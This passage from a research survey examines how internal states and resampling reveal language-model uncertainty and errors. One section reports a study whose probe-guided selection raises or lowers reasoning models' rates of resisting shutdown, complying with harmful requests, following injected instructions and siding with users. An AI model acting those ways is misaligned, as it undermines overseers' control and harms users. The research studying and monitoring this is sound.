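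The path probe had a lower AURC than the probability of the model's top answer in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. In the other four, it was worse by at most 0.20 points. The largest gain was 21.83 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where AURC fell from 50.51 to 28.68. Path features alone, without any output probability, beat the baseline in 35 combinations. The results for Llama-3.1-8B illustrate the range (lower is better):

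| Dataset | Top answer's probability | Path features alone | Path features and top probability | Hidden states of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.47 | 25.62 | 22.65 | 24.64 |
| CosmosQA | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.58 | 3.73 |
| HellaSwag | 30.14 | 30.45 | 26.87 | 25.51 |
| HaluDial | 29.07 | 23.98 | 22.48 | 19.93 |
| HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.77 | 21.13 | 13.02 |

Gains tended to be larger where the baseline was worse (rank correlation 0.78). This is partly because AURC can't fall below zero. For Qwen2.5-72B on CosmosQA, the baseline AURC was only 1.85, so no method could have improved it by more than 1.85 points.

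Like the raw entropies that Obeso and colleagues used, the baseline is not trained on right and wrong answers. Rescaling the top probability would not improve its AURC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a classifier trained on all four option probabilities might learn, for instance, that a model picks "A" too often and give those answers lower confidence scores. The study does not include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires access to the network's internals.

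Better evidence comes from comparing answers with similar top probabilities. The researchers sorted answers into bins by top probability and measured AUROC within each bin. Outside the highest bin, the top probability scored about 0.5 to 0.6, as expected, since it hardly varies within a bin. The path probe did better in nearly every bin. The path features therefore contain information that the top probability lacks, although the other three option probabilities might contain some of it.

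### Path features and full hidden states

The last column of the table comes from a larger, nonlinear probe that Eusebi and colleagues trained on the hidden states of every layer. They report that the path probe matched or outperformed it in 24 of the 45 combinations. In their full results, the path probe scored higher in nine of these, the same in one and up to 0.63 points lower in 14. On HaluDial and HaluSum, the hidden-state probe scored higher for all nine models. The gap on HaluSum was 8.11 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.46 for DeepSeek-7B.

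The path features are an interpretable summary of the computation, but the results don't prove that the path holds information the states lack. A path is the sequence of states across layers, so a probe with access to all the states has nearly everything it needs to reconstruct the path. Subtracting one state from the next gives the combined update from attention and the MLP, but not how much came from each. The path features scored up to 1.99 points higher in some comparisons, but the probe on the full states may have overfit. With 6,500 training questions, a probe with 600 inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns than one with 100,000.

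Paths look better when compared with a probe on just one layer, but the result is harder to interpret. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) reports that a classifier on the whole sequence of layers beat linear probes on single layers, and that no single layer was best for every dataset. Using every layer removes the need to choose one. However, the classifier also used many more hidden states than a single-layer probe, which could explain its advantage.

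### What the path of a wrong answer looks like

The path probe's main advantage is that researchers can inspect its weights. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, the weights were concentrated in the last quarter of the network. Long late steps predicted an error, while steps in line with the running sum predicted a right answer. Eusebi and colleagues interpret the errors as a premature commitment followed by a late correction. The weights support the late correction better than the premature commitment, because halfway through the network, alignment with the endpoint predicted a right answer.

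On CosmosQA, the weights were smaller and more spread out, and the largest was for steps at right angles to the final direction, around the middle of the network. The researchers also compared a right and a wrong MMLU answer from the same model, which had given each a probability of about 0.97. The wrong answer's path was unusually straight in the second half of the network, although straight paths predicted right answers on HaluSum. This is only one pair, but it fits the wider finding that the signs of an error vary by task, which Azizian and colleagues also found for probes on single states.

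### Similar probability paths for right and wrong answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, came to the seemingly opposite conclusion that a model processes a question in mostly the same way whether or not it is uncertain. They treated wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as uncertain and tracked the probability of each answer letter through the layers.

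Their method, the Tuned Lens, refines the earlier Logit Lens. The Logit Lens takes the hidden state after a middle layer and converts it directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The results can be misleading because middle layers may represent information differently from the last one. The Tuned Lens first applies a small correction to the state, trained separately for each layer so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that this training target prevents the lens from learning anything the model has not computed.

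Kim and colleagues tested five models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 11 datasets. For each model, they tracked the probability of its eventual choice across the layers and averaged the results separately for right and wrong answers. In both groups, the probability rose abruptly at about the same layers, but it ended up lower for wrong answers.

They also measured prediction depth, the layer at which the model settles on its final answer. If the leading option after each of six layers is B, C, A, C, C and C, the prediction depth is 4. The model tended to settle slightly later when its answer was wrong. The correlations between being wrong and settling late were almost always positive but usually weak, though the paper's text and table give different figures. According to the text, 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.300. In the table, 81 of 85 (95%) are positive,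 58 (68%) are below 0.300, and the maximum is 0.484.

The difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets the model was better at. Kim and colleagues, who describe their work as exploratory, take this as preliminary evidence that more capable models adapt more to uncertainty. But the trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and not in the larger ones.

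### How both results can hold

The Tuned Lens reduces each state to a few option probabilities, whereas the path features also reflect movement that leaves those probabilities unchanged. Suppose a state has two numbers and the lens reading depends only on the first. A right answer's state moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ to $(5, 0)$, and a wrong answer's from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$. The lens gives both answers the same reading at each layer, but the path's coherence is 1 for the right answer and 0.51 for the wrong one.

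Kim and colleagues compared average curves, which can coincide even if individual paths differ in ways that help predict errors. The path probe scores each answer separately using hundreds of features, so it can combine many differences too small to see in an average. Prediction depth might be one of these weak signals.

In early layers, the design of the lens may make right and wrong answers look alike. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early Tuned Lens readings, averaged over many prompts, give tokens about the same probability as the final output does, while the Logit Lens greatly underestimates the probability of common tokens in those layers. Training a lens to match the output favors typical probabilities when a state contains little information about the answer. If the lens falls back on them, similar early readings are weak evidence that the states are similar.

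The results of Kim and colleagues therefore count against simple detectors, such as one that flags an answer because the model settled on it late, but they don't rule out a signal elsewhere in the states. *TriLens* (2026) proposes a more detailed detector that applies the Logit Lens at each layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and records the entropy of each reading.

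A middle layer sometimes contains information that the final output has partly lost. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, models predicted sequences from an artificial random process whose true probabilities were known. Tuned Lens readings were closest to those probabilities in early to middle layers and slightly further away in later layers, perhaps because the models' original training had more influence there. This is a reason to look before the last layer, but it doesn't favour following the prediction through several layers over reading just one, since a probe on a well-chosen middle layer could pick up the same information.

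### Other measures of change across layers

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to detect whether a layer's update comes mainly from the text or from the model's stored knowledge. At each layer, they compare two distributions over the tokens in the context: how strongly the layer attends to each token, and how far the layer's total update points towards each token's hidden state. They take agreement between the two as a sign that attention drove the update, and disagreement as a sign that the MLP contributed more. They score this comparison for each token of the answer, average the scores at each layer, and use a small classifier to turn the averages into a hallucination score.

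In tests with three models and four datasets, the ICR Probe had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations. In the other two, both on TriviaQA, an earlier probe on hidden states scored higher, with 0.823 against 0.768 for Qwen2.5 and 0.765 against 0.733 for Llama-3. The researchers also replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution, which leaves only the direction of the update. AUROC on Gemma-2 fell from between 0.800 and 0.844 to between 0.772 and 0.799. Most of the signal remained without any comparison to attention, so a high score from the probe is not good evidence of a conflict between text and memory.

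Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how widely a token's hidden states are spread across the layers. One of their measures is circular variance:

$$c = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \hat{h}_\ell \right\rVert$$

where $\hat{h}_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ scaled to length 1 and $L$ is the number of layers. If all the states point the same way, $c$ is 0. If half point along $(1, 0)$ and half along $(0, 1)$, it is 0.29. A second measure, based on the covariance of the states, captures their spread in both length and direction.

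Both measures would stay the same if the layers were shuffled, so they measure spread rather than a trajectory. Srey and colleagues combined them with token entropy and got an average AUROC of 0.763 on Ministral-8B, compared with 0.755 for full hidden states. Without token entropy, the two measures reached 0.713. This suggests that a detector can do fairly well without using the order of the layers, though it doesn't show how much the order would add.

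Srey and colleagues chose such general measures because stricter assumptions about the path had failed. They tested an earlier method, Chain-of-Embedding, which scores answers with a fixed formula based on the size and angle of the changes between layers. On science questions, one version had an AUROC of 0.654 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is far worse than guessing.

Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, separate attention from the MLP by experiment. They run the model normally on an answer, then run it again with noise added to the input, which usually lowers the probability of the answer. In further runs with the same noise, they restore the output of one attention part or one MLP at one layer to its value in the normal run. The score for that part is

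$$S = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

with the probabilities averaged over the answer's tokens. For example, if noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 and restoring one MLP gives 0.2, the score is −0.2.

Most scores were negative, which Bu and colleagues attribute to a clash between the restored part and the noisy state around it. The drops tended to be larger for wrong answers. A small classifier trained on all the scores outperformed the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.949 and the ICR Probe's was 0.770.

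On that benchmark, attention scores alone reached 0.914 and MLP scores alone reached 0.897. Keeping the two sets of scores separate helped, but most of the gain seems to come from measuring how the answer responds to noise. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a model with 32 layers requires 64 restored runs in addition to the normal and noisy ones, although each run processes a finished answer instead of generating a new one.

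### New tasks, longer answers and causal use

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that subtracting one layer's state from the next weakens surface information that stays the same, such as vocabulary or format. For example, if one number in the state encodes the topic and is 5 at both layers, the difference is 0, and a probe can't use it to recognise the topic. This is a plausible reason why changes between layers might transfer to new tasks better than the states themselves.

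The evidence for better transfer is mixed. Srey and colleagues tested probes on tasks absent from their training data. The average AUROC for hidden states fell by 0.217, to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. For spread measures combined with token entropy, it fell by 0.122, to 0.606, which is still poor. Token entropy may account for some of the difference. The ICR Probe lost an average of 8.6% on new datasets, compared with 10.2% and 11.7% for two hidden-state probes.

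Bu and colleagues report much better transfer, with losses of at most 0.044 AUROC. They count an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, so a probe might score better on any dataset by detecting long or unusually phrased answers. Their method still kept its lead under looser and stricter overlap thresholds.

Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and task. In preliminary tests that left a dataset out of training, the probe outperformed the top answer's probability in only some cases. Their method also requires a single position where the model chooses its answer. In free text, a claim can span many tokens and a model may write several sentences before it reaches an answer, so it is unclear which token's path to measure.

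None of these studies tests whether a model uses its own uncertainty. Eusebi and colleagues observe the path without altering it, for instance by shrinking an unusually long late step to see whether the model changes its answer or expresses more doubt. Bu and colleagues intervene in the network, but only to produce inputs for their classifier. Restoring an MLP's output measures how strongly the answer's probability depends on that output in a noisy run. It doesn't isolate an uncertainty signal, so it can't show that the model acts on one.

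## How the range of possible answers changes word by word

A path through the layers describes the prediction of a single token. In a longer response, the model's uncertainty can rise and fall many times before the final answer appears. To test whether an internal measure follows those changes, a researcher needs a separate estimate of the uncertainty at each word. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced forking-paths analysis, which provides this estimate by restarting the model from every point in a text and counting the final answers it reaches.

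### Restarting the model at each token

The analysis starts from one generated text, the base path, which stays fixed. At each position, the researchers list the tokens the model might plausibly have written there, including the one it did write. For each of these tokens, they cut the text off just before that position, insert the token and have the model complete the text many times. A second language model extracts the final answer from each completion. Together, the answers give the outcome distribution at position $t$:

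$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave to token $w$ at that position, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers among the completions that start with $w$. (The original version also weights each completion by its own probability, so a few likely completions can dominate the estimate.)

Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and about to write either "add" or "subtract", with a probability of 0.5 each. Answer A comes up in 27 of 30 completions that start with "add" and 3 of 30 that start with "subtract". The probability of A at this position is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The base path continues with "add", so every later restart includes that word, and the probability of A rises to 0.9 at the next position. Bigelow and colleagues call a token like this a forking token, meaning that a plausible alternative in its place would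 have led to a very different outcome.

Suppose instead that the choice is between "so" and "thus", again with a probability of 0.5 each, and 27 of 30 completions end in A either way. Token entropy is 1 bit in both examples, but here the choice of word makes no difference to the answer, so an uncertain token need not cause a sudden jump. A jump does require an uncertain token, because writing a token that had probability $p$ can change the probability of any final answer by at most $1 - p$. A jump of 0.4 therefore requires a token with a probability of 0.6 or less.

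### An independent yardstick

The outcome distribution is computed by counting final answers, without using the hidden states, so it can serve as an independent check on a probe at every token. But it measures which answers the model is likely to reach, which can differ from what the model has worked out so far. Suppose a model that always multiplies correctly starts on 17 × 24. Every restart ends in 408, so the outcome distribution puts all its weight on 408 from the first word, even if the model doesn't compute 408 until several lines later. A probe that looks for the answer could fail at the first word because the model hasn't computed it yet, even though the final answer isn't uncertain. The outcome distribution also doesn't show whether the likely answer is right.

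Reducing the distribution to its entropy loses information, including which answer is most likely. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the leading answer changes but the entropy is 0.72 bits both times. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked outcome distributions in sixteen open models on four sets of questions. They found that texts written by different models for the same question could have similar entropy throughout but differ in which answer was most likely and whether that answer was correct.

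The main drawback is the amount of text the model must generate. For a 150-token answer with two plausible tokens at each position, generating 30 completions from each token gives 9,000 completions. These average about 75 tokens, for a total of 675,000. Doubling the length of the answer quadruples the total, because there are twice as many completions and they are twice as long on average. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per text, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

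### Stable stretches and sudden jumps

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to find forks automatically by detecting change points, the positions where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly. The share of texts with at least one change point was 0% for keeping track of a coin, 7% for short stories, 27% to 43% for mathematics and general questions, and 63% for joining the last letters of several names.

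In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all restarts gave the answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. A measurement at the last token would give a confidence of about 100%, and one at the first token about 40%. Other forks occurred at words or symbols that seem unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by".

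Forks that are unlikely at each token can become likely over a text. If each of 20 tokens has a 5% chance of being replaced by one that changes the likely outcome, the chance of avoiding all 20 changes is 36%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of avoiding every large change over a whole text and found averages between 13% and 33% depending on the task.

These estimates are noisy because they come from limited samples. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined this noise using 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. They restarted a Llama model at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence, with 200 completions for each plausible token, and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total. The probabilities seemed to fluctuate constantly when estimated from few completions, but most of the fluctuation disappeared with hundreds,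 leaving long flat or slowly drifting stretches separated by sharp change points.

The differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of completions, as expected if they come from sampling alone. For an answer with a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 completions and 0.035 with 200.

This affects how to read the results of Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues, who sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 throughout a text, successive estimates will still differ by about 0.14 on average, and the more likely answer will often seem to change. The researchers report that the most accurate combinations of model and task showed less movement and settled on an answer earlier. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, because estimates fluctuate less when one answer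 is much more likely than the other.

*Forking Fast* also describes a method that needs fewer completions. It first locates the change points, then averages the counts from neighbouring positions without averaging across a change point. For example, ten positions in a flat stretch with 20 completions each together provide about as much information as 200 completions at one position. In tests on the Llama model with restarts at every fourth token, smoothed estimates from 30 completions were as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from about 100. With 100 completions, smoothing no longer helped.

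The savings are smallest near forks, where an accurate reference measurement matters most. For the 21 questions with the largest forks, smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than raw ones. Restarting less often also blurs the forks. With 30 completions, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 when restarting at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth. Both models are small and all the questions are multiple-choice, so longer or more open answers may behave differently. According to the paper, Silico, an autonomous AI agent made by the company Goodfire, produced the research and the first draft under human direction.

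### Steering at uncertain moments

Even with these savings, the analysis takes too long to run while a model is answering a user. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states could provide the same information. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and four problems from sets of mathematics and science questions. They chose problems with high model uncertainty, where the most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts.

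In their main example, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit, option B. The model answered a 3% loss, option D. The outcome distribution shifted sharply towards D at token 114, when the model wrote "loss" in "we can calculate the loss".

Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards B. They collected 500 texts that ended in B and 500 that ended in another answer, and subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's:

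$$s_t = \frac{1}{500}\sum h_t^{(B)} - \frac{1}{500}\sum h_t^{(\text{not } B)}$$

They computed this vector at many positions and kept the one that best separated the two groups in new texts, with an accuracy of about 80%. In this example, it came from token 200 at layer 12. For each token of the base path, they added the vector to the hidden state at that token and at every token the model wrote afterwards, and sampled ten continuations. They defined steering success as the share of continuations that ended in B, minus the probability of B without steering. For example, if seven of ten steered continuations end in B and the probability without steering is 0.4, the success is 0.3.

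Steering worked fairly well up to token 114, then its success dropped to nearly zero. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between steering success and the normal probability of B was 0.57, and the average for the four problems was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain of its final answer.

However, the probability of B doesn't measure uncertainty. If it were 0.99, the model would be almost certain of its answer. In the book example, the probability of B and the uncertainty fall together because B becomes unlikely as D becomes almost certain. Neighbouring tokens also have similar values, so the correlation is based on fewer independent data points than there are tokens. Both curves drop at the same token, which is better evidence of a connection, but it comes from only four problems.

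The model could be easier to steer at uncertain moments even if it doesn't use a stored estimate of its uncertainty, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability more when that probability is close to 0.5. Suppose the steering vector always adds 2 to the log-odds of B. If B has a probability of 0.5, steering raises it to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. If B has a probability of 0.01, steering raises it only to 0.07, a gain of 0.06.

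The words already written may also make steering harder. After "we can calculate the loss", an answer of "3% profit" would contradict the text. To show that the model uses an estimate of its uncertainty, an experiment would need to change that estimate without changing the preferred answer, then test whether the model behaves differently, for instance by expressing doubt or checking its work.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of a small internal change redirecting a text at a fork. The researchers weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that makes common tokens more likely. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations,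 not as a causal analysis of the forks.

### Predicting the outcome distribution from hidden states

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict Llama's outcome distribution from its hidden state at each token, using ten algebra problems. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution $q$ is from the true one:

$$D(o \,\|\, q) = \sum_a o(a) \ln \frac{o(a)}{q(a)}$$

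It is 0 for a perfect prediction. For comparison, they trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model, as it read Llama's text. Gemma has access to the same words but not to Llama's internal computation.

| Prediction from | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
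| Llama's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |

If the true probabilities of two answers are 0.9 and 0.1, a prediction of 0.71 and 0.29 has a divergence of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.63 and 0.37 has a divergence of 0.19. Llama's own states therefore gave better predictions, but Gemma's gave almost nine-tenths as much improvement over always choosing the most common answer. Most of the information seems to be available to another model that reads the text.

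The remaining gap may reflect something specific to Llama, as Zur and colleagues suggest. It could also arise because Gemma is smaller and perhaps worse at interpreting text. Obeso and colleagues found that larger models were better at detecting errors in other models' text, so a larger outside model might have closed the gap.

Zur and colleagues' data split is a bigger problem. They trained the probes on some token positions and tested them on others, apparently within the same texts, a kind of split that Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided. Outcome distributions stay almost constant over long stretches, so either model's probe could do well just by detecting that a test token is close to a training token.

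A hidden state can help predict the final answer without containing a plan for reaching it, so the poster by Zur, Bigelow and colleagues goes beyond the evidence when it summarises the finding as "LLMs seem to know where their paths will lead". *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict up to eight tokens ahead in written reasoning and found that hidden states generally contain limited information about what comes next. They contained information about what comes further ahead only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

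### Predicting behaviour after each sentence

Resampling takes less compute when researchers use it only to label training data. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses it this way to train a forecaster that then works from a single text. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, trained probes on such labels and tested them on new prompts.

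Researchers studied four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as complying with a harmful request or taking the user's side in a dispute. For each prompt, they generated ten responses, then restarted generation after every sentence to estimate the probability of the behaviour. They trained a linear probe to predict that probability from the hidden state at the end of the sentence. The training and test sets each had 100 prompts per behaviour, with no overlap.

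The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur in 64% to 91% of cases. Their average error was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form answers and 0.2 to 0.3 for questions with two options. They clearly outperformed random guesses and a constant prediction of the dataset's average, but these are weak baselines. A probe could beat both by learning which requests the model usually refuses, without detecting any change within a response.

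Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on final answers, where the behaviour has already occurred. These probes were much worse at predicting the outcome early in the reasoning. They conclude that models represent future and past behaviour differently. This is plausible, but the probes might also fail because hidden states in the reasoning differ from those in final answers for other reasons. The result also suggests a weakness in Zur and colleagues' steering experiment. Their steering vector came from near the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may represent a stated answer better than a developing preference.

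Better evidence that the probes follow changes within a response comes from using them to control the model. At each step, the model wrote ten candidates for the next sentence, a nonlinear probe scored them, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. All ten candidates follow the same prompt and the same earlier text, so a probe that only recognised the prompt would be no help in choosing. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the method changed all six behaviours considerably:

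| Behaviour | Selecting against it | No selection | Selecting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring quick rewards | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Resisting shutdown | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Following injected instructions | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Taking the user's side | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

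The effects were often smaller in the other models. The method usually didn't damage the quality of the text, whereas adding a steering vector often did. But when the program selected for taking the user's side, 15% of the DeepSeek model's responses were unusable because they didn't follow the required format.

The method selects among candidate sentences at every step and doesn't use the probe to decide when to intervene. It also leaves the hidden states unchanged, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Kortukov and colleagues also didn't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. A candidate sentence such as "I shouldn't help with this" would point to a refusal from its text alone.

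### Locating the turning points

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests more directly whether a measure can find the places where the likely outcome changes. Four models solved competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. The researchers sampled 16 continuations at each of up to 128 line breaks per solution to estimate the probability of a correct answer. They then used each measure to choose ten line breaks, connected the probabilities at those points with straight lines, and added up the differences between these lines and the full curve. The total is small if the ten points include the main bends in the curve.

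Three of the measures detect changes in the answer the model favours. The simplest interrupts the text with "So the final answer is" and compares the model's next-token probabilities with those at the previous line break. Another uses the Logit Lens to track how strongly each layer favours the eventual answer. The third projects the hidden state onto a direction fitted to texts in which the model's confidence rises or falls.

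One of these three measures came first in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by a small margin. On the science questions, their average errors were about 5.94 to 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5, which chose the important steps by reading the text. The fitted direction in the hidden states was also barely more accurate than interrupting the model to ask for its answer, which requires no access to its internals. Token entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks without looking at the content, as one would expect if much of the entropy comes from choices like "so" or "thus".

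## Whether a running record beats a single reading

Restarting a model from every token is too slow for everyday use, so many researchers record a signal that is faster to compute at each token and look for patterns in the record. The record may predict errors better than a single reading because the order of the readings matters. For example, uncertainty that falls steadily may be a better sign than uncertainty that keeps returning. But the record may also do better just because it contains more readings. Shuffling the readings is the simplest way to tell these explanations apart, because it keeps every reading and removes only their order.

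### Summarising a trace of uncertainty

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and small logic puzzles (ProntoQA), writing out their reasoning. At each token, the researchers computed token entropy and two other measures:

$$U_C = p(1-p) \qquad U_E = \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2$$

$U_C$ uses only $p$, the probability of the token the model wrote, and is highest when $p$ is 0.5. It can fall while entropy rises. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, $U_C$ is 0.25 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand others share the rest equally, $U_C$ falls to 0.13 but the entropy rises to about 6.3 nats.

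$U_E$ is the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, so it measures how strongly $p$ would respond to small changes in those weights. The idea is that training makes some probabilities stable, and one that is still sensitive reflects a gap in what the model has learned. $U_E$ is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, although it depends on approximations that the researchers say nobody can strictly verify.

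They computed each measure for both the next token and the model's final answer, which gives six time series per text. They then reduced each series to five numbers: its means over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the text, the slope of a straight line fitted to the readings, and $r^2$, which is 1 if the readings lie exactly on that line. For example, the readings 2, 1, 1, 0 have a slope of −0.6 and an $r^2$ of 0.9. Reversing their order changes the slope to +0.6 but leaves $r^2$ and the overall mean the same.

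A logistic regression on these 30 numbers predicted whether the final answer was right. The table compares the regression's AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an earlier score based on how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

| Model | GSM8K: 30 features | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: 30 features | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
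| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The features did well on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA they were close to chance for two of the five models. The comparison with Self-Certainty also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Self-Certainty is a single untrained score, while the regression uses 30 inputs and is trained on labelled examples. The study doesn't include a classifier trained only on each series' overall mean, or one trained only on the length of the text.

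As the text grew, the regression put more weight on slope and $r^2$ and less on the three means. This is weak evidence that the order of the readings matters, because the features overlap. A high early mean and a low late mean almost always produce a negative slope, so the regression can shift weight between the means and the slope without changing its predictions much. The three means also contain some information about order, since they separate the beginning of the text from the end.

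It is also unclear how uncertainty changes as a model generates a wrong answer. According to the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply and less linearly when the answer is right, but according to the discussion section, a steeper and more linear fall is a sign of a wrong answer. The detailed results mostly support the abstract on steepness, but the models differ on linearity. The traces were more linear for right answers in Llama-3.1 and for wrong answers in the two models trained specifically to reason.

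### More readings or their order

*Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for records over single readings. In its system, a small model writes most of the answer and a larger one adds a short passage when the answer seems likely to fail, so the system must predict failure while the small model is still writing. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, signals at a single token predicted failure at about chance level, with AUCs from 0.474 to 0.531. The best single feature of the whole record reached 0.803, and all 85 features together reached 0.864.

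Of the 85 features, 84 come from 12 series, such as entropy and the margin between the top two tokens. Each series is reduced to seven numbers: its mean, maximum, minimum, 10th and 90th percentiles, standard deviation and slope. The remaining feature is the length of the text. Of the seven numbers, only the slope depends on the order of the values in the series. Series that record changes from token to token could also capture some information about order. But most of the strongest single features that Trivedi and colleagues list, such as the maximum entropy, don't depend on order.

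Averaging alone, which ignores the order of the readings, could produce a gap this large. Suppose token entropy averages 0.5 in right answers and 0.6 in wrong ones, but varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a single reading has an AUC of only 0.53. The average of 200 independent readings has an AUC of 0.84, because most of the random variation cancels out.

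Slopes were among the features with the largest weights in the full predictor, so order may explain part of the rise from 0.803 to 0.864. Length may also explain part of it. A wrong answer may run long because the problem is hard, or because the model repeats itself until it reaches the limit of 1,280 tokens.

Prediction was much weaker early in the text, especially on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems:

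| Small model | Problems | After 16 tokens | After 128 tokens | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 0.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 1B | MATH-500 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 0.5B | MATH-500 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The whole text includes the model's final answer, so a high score there doesn't show that the predictor could have given a warning in time. *Tracing Uncertainty* reports an AUROC of up to 0.801 from just the first 300 tokens of GSM8K solutions, but 300 tokens may cover the entire solution. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues, complete GSM8K solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 274.5 tokens. The 0.801 probably comes from Qwen-2.5, which is the only one of the five models to score above 0.8 on whole GSM8K texts and isn't one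 of the two trained to write long reasoning.

The predictor is still useful. With help from GPT-4o-mini at moments the predictor chose, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.8% to 88.8%. Help on a fixed schedule raised it to at most 75.0%. When the researchers instead let the Llama model finish, applied the predictor once, and sent the flagged problems to GPT-4o-mini, accuracy reached 87.8%. With about 200 problems, the standard error is around 2 percentage points, so the 1-point difference doesn't show that tracking the text during generation gives better accuracy than one decision at the end.

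### Shuffling the words

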